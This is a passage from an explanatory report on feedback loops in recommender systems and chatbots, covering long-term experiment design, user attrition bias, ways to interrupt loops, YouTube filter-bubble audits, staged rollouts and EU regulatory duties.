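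The team solved the problem by adding a second phase to the experiment. Suppose one group sees the usual adverts for three months while another sees more. Google then shows both groups the same adverts. If the second group now clicks less, its earlier experience must be the cause, because nothing else differs between the groups.

That design gives no results until the treatment ends, so Hohnhold and colleagues added a daily comparison. Each day, Google picked a new random set of people from a large pool that normally saw the usual adverts, and gave them the heavier load for that day only. These newcomers saw the same adverts that day as the long-exposed group but had different histories. The team used this comparison to follow users' learning as it happened in ten experiments on the number and ranking of adverts. Users' willingness to click approached a new level along a roughly exponential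 curve, and one learning rate fitted all ten experiments.

If a change follows an exponential curve and half of it happens in the first month, a two-week test captures only 28 percent of the eventual change, while a three-month test captures 88 percent. Google's studies typically exposed people for about three months. Pandora's listeners took four or five times as long to settle, so there is no standard test length.

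Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) found in *Focus on the Long-Term* that users become less or more inclined to click adverts ("ads blindness" and "sightedness") depending on the quality of the adverts they have previously seen or clicked. Google then cut the number of adverts in its mobile search by about half over two years, and the team reports that this was good for both users and the business. Short tests might have supported showing more adverts, because users need time to learn to ignore them.

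Personalised feeds complicate these designs. After three months, the system's profiles of the exposed users have changed too, so the same algorithm will still show them different things. *Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems* (Munro, Jones and colleagues, 2023) shows that the daily comparison gives a biased estimate of user learning when a system personalises. It proposes experiments that also intervene in the personalisation.

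Staggered start dates can help separate the causes. Suppose a company gives a new feed to one random group in January and another in March, and keeps a third on the old feed. The January group watches 4 percent more than the third group in its first week and 10 percent more in its tenth. The March group starts that same week and watches 6 percent more than the third group. The March group's first-week lead is two points larger than the January group's was, so two of the January group's six points of growth come from retraining, the season or some other change that affects everyone on the new feed, and the other four built up with exposure.

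To divide those four points further, the company could restore some of the January group's stored profiles to their state before the new feed. If these people's lead falls from 10 to 7 percent, three of the four points came from changes in the profiles and one from changes in the people. This calculation is valid only if the separate effects add up, which they may not do in a strong loop.

### When dissatisfied users disappear from the record

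People drop out of long experiments, and those who leave differ from those who stay. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (Xiu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) studied this in the logs of a smartphone voice assistant. Reviewers judged whether the assistant had been helpful in one interaction for each of about 14,000 users. A day after an unhelpful response, users were about 3 percentage points less likely to have returned than similar users who had received a helpful one. The difference was no longer significant after about a week. The researchers could not randomise who got an unhelpful response, but adjusted for factors including the type of request and earlier use.

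The study also followed new users for six months. In the first month, the wording of their requests was 30 percent less predictable than that of existing users, but this difference gradually disappeared. Some people learned what the assistant could handle. Others left, and those who left early had used much less predictable wording than those who stayed. The assistant was nearly three times as likely to fail on unusual requests as on ordinary ones. Its measured success rate could therefore rise even if the assistant didn't improve, because people had stopped asking for what it couldn't do.

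A survey of active users has the same problem. Suppose 60 of 100 users are satisfied. All 60 return, but only 28 of the 40 dissatisfied users do. A survey of the remaining 88 would find 68 percent satisfied, up from the true 60 percent. Xiu and colleagues use this 30-point gap in return rates only as an illustration. They measured a 3-point gap a day after a single bad response, which would make the error less than one point. Repeated bad responses might widen the gap.

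The simplest remedy is to keep counting everyone who was in the experiment at the start. Goli and colleagues recorded zero hours for listeners who had stopped using Pandora. Only about 14 million of the 34 million people in their analysis were active in the final month. About 40 percent of the drop in listening came from people who didn't listen at all that month, which an analysis of only active listeners would have missed.

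For companies that use logged requests to evaluate an assistant, Xiu and colleagues recommend sampling separately from frequent and infrequent users and from common and unusual requests. They also advise keeping the exploratory requests that people make before they adapt to the system.

### Interrupting the loop inside the system

A company can interrupt a harmful loop at several points, including the output, where it can reserve some places in the feed for randomly chosen items. This usually slowed narrowing in the simulations by Jiang and colleagues, and it gives the system evidence about items it would otherwise drop. The loss of engagement depends on how much people dislike random items. If they engage with them half as often as with ranked ones, reserving 2 percent of places reduces engagement by 1 percent. Random exploration also needs its own monitoring, since the Chinese sleep-reminder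 campaign seems to have worked as forced exploration and increased night-time use.

A system can also limit how often a topic or item appears in its output. Users may partly undo the limit by engaging more with what remains, as they did when Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded posts on Facebook. The limit therefore has to apply after ranking, regardless of a post's score.

Slower updates give people more calendar time to notice a problem, but they make recommendations less accurate. The loss was 8.3 percent for Pinterest's daily user profiles but very small in ByteDance's simulation with advertising data.

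Retraining less often also doesn't necessarily reduce the loop gain, and it can widen the swings in a loop that overshoots. Gated updates partly avoid these drawbacks. The company trains new models as often as it likes but releases one only if it passes tests on the outcome of concern.

Those tests are more reliable with data that the system hasn't influenced, such as ratings of randomly chosen items or crimes that residents report themselves. Another approach is to correct the data statistically. Ensign and colleagues did this for police patrols by discarding discoveries from heavily patrolled districts. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2025) proposes a correction for recommenders. A film may have high ratings because the system mostly recommended it to people who were likely to enjoy it. The method adjusts for the system's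 predictions to estimate how recommending the film affects ratings. In simulations, it gave better recommendations than earlier corrections. But a correction can't create evidence about films that the system never showed to certain kinds of people, so some exploration is still necessary.

Chatbots have a related problem when they receive the same claim in several forms. A user might tell a chatbot about a symptom, paste its summary into a later message, and then quote a friend who read the summary. The model may treat these as three separate pieces of evidence. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small language models to count a repeated claim only once. After eight repetitions, an ordinarily trained version of one model, Qwen3-4B, shifted its answer by about 1 unit of log-odds on average, enough to move 50 percent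 confidence to 73 percent. With the new training, the shift was 0.09 units, enough to move 50 percent to 52 percent.

The model still responded to new observations, so it hadn't just learned to ignore everything. Huang and colleagues also simulated a loop in which a more confident model caused simulated users to repeat its claims more often. The training reduced three measures of error by 65 to 91 percent across the two models. However, the prompts always stated whether a report was new or a repetition. Ordinary conversations rarely include such labels, and the training doesn't address how to find out where a claim came from.

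### Clearing a feed

Users can also try to change a feed by watching different things. Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021), in *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, tested this in March 2021 with ten bots on each of five topics. Each bot watched 40 videos promoting a conspiracy theory and then 40 debunking it. In preliminary tests, they could detect recommendations narrowing towards misinformation after 20 videos in some cases and after 30 or more in others.

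The researchers scored the top ten recommendations beside each video from −1, if all of them debunked misinformation, to 1, if all promoted it. The scores for four topics were:

| Conspiracy theory | Start | After 40 promoting videos | After 40 debunking videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 attacks | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Chemicals in aircraft trails | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Flat earth | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.47 |
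| Faked moon landing | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.42 |

For 9/11, the share of videos promoting the conspiracy rose from 14 to 43 percent and then fell to 13. Recommendations about vaccines also got significantly worse and then improved. For the other three topics, watching 40 videos promoting the conspiracy did not make recommendations significantly worse, so there was little to reverse. The debunking videos still left recommendations on aircraft trails and the flat earth better than at the start.

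Watching forty videos of up to half an hour each takes a long time, but fewer may be enough. Tomlein and colleagues labelled recommendations only at the beginning and end of the viewing phases, so the table doesn't show when the improvement happened. Srba, Moro and colleagues extended the audit in *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles* (2023) and found a sudden drop in misinformation once the bots began watching debunking videos. They take this as a sign that recommendations depend strongly on context. If so, a few videos promoting misinformation could bring it back just as suddenly.

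The homepage recovered less. Srba and colleagues report that the share of homepage videos promoting 9/11 conspiracies rose from 3 to 19 percent and was still 15 percent after the debunking videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiment, where YouTube's homepage recommendations took longer than its sidebar recommendations to stop reflecting earlier viewing. Corrective viewing can therefore appear to have worked in one part of a service while another part still bases its recommendations on the old history.

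Deleting the history is much quicker. Before their audit, Tomlein and colleagues watched five videos on each of a few topics, used Google's option to delete all activity, and found no trace of those videos in the homepage, recommendations or search results. This was a brief check, and a long history might leave more behind. Resetting an account also removes useful personalisation and returns it to the stage when a few views have the most influence. The reset doesn't change the user, who may watch the same videos again. Clearing a chatbot's memory likewise removes what the system stored but leaves the beliefs the user formed in earlier conversations.

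### New users and staged releases

Resets would matter less if early choices did not narrow the feed so much. A platform could show new users a wide range of subjects before personalising strongly, or a chatbot could offer different example requests in a user's first few sessions. Xiu and colleagues note that several voice assistants already give newcomers sample conversations, but recommend them as a way to teach people which requests work. Such samples could make everyone's requests more alike. Offering each new user a different random selection would add variety and let the company test whether first attempts have lasting effects. None of these audits or experiments measured how varied onboarding affects a loop.

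In a staged release, a company gives a new version to perhaps 1 percent of users, then 10, then 50, and checks the results at each stage. With a rollback rule, the company decides in advance which result will make it return to the old version. This makes it harder to dismiss a bad result on the grounds that users like the product. OpenAI overruled its expert testers on those grounds before the GPT-4o release.

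If the effect on each user grows as the company expands the rollout from 1 to 10 to 50 percent of users, the cause may be a loop that runs through shared training data or contact between users. But users in the first stage have had the new version longest, so the company should compare people who have just received it at each stage. A harmless result at 1 percent is weak evidence against this kind of loop. Each stage has to last long enough to include several retrainings.

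To roll back fully, the company needs to restore the old model and discard the profiles built up under the new one, or the old model will act on them. It may also need to keep the affected records out of the next training run. Even then, users keep the habits they formed with the new version.

### Legal duties in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU some legal duties to look for such problems. Under Article 34, they must assess the serious risks their services create, including risks to minors, elections and mental health, and consider how their recommender systems contribute. They must do this every year and before they deploy any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find, for example by testing and adapting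 their recommender systems.

In 2024, the European Commission used the duty to assess features before deployment to act against TikTok, without having to wait for evidence that users had formed habits. In April, TikTok launched an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain. It rewarded users for watching videos, liking them and following creators. The Commission opened proceedings on the grounds that TikTok had not first assessed the risks, including addiction. TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and in August the Commission made binding TikTok's commitment to withdraw them permanently from the EU.

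In February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that the addictive design of TikTok's main app breaches the Act, citing infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. A company that breaks the Act can be fined up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

Articles 34 and 35 don't mention feedback loops or specify how long a test must last. A platform could assess a feature with a two-week A/B test and miss an effect that takes a year to develop. The platform could still find the effect in its yearly assessment, but only if it has kept a suitable comparison group.

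Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence "input for future operations", and must take measures against any such loops. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices, so the article would apply to a lending model that keeps learning from the repayments of people it approved. Social media feeds and general chatbots are not high-risk merely because they adapt to users. It is less clear whether a model "continues to learn" if its developer retrains it offline and releases a new version every few months.

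Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on their performance throughout their lifetime. This could reveal a loop that makes a system less accurate but miss one that makes its predictions come true. A bank whose interest rates caused some of the defaults it predicted could still have perfectly calibrated predictions. To find the loop, it would need to compare similar borrowers who were charged different rates.

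The AI Act as adopted in 2024 set most high-risk duties to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to start in August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Whether Articles 15 and 72 already bind a provider therefore depends on the kind of system and the outcome of that proposal.
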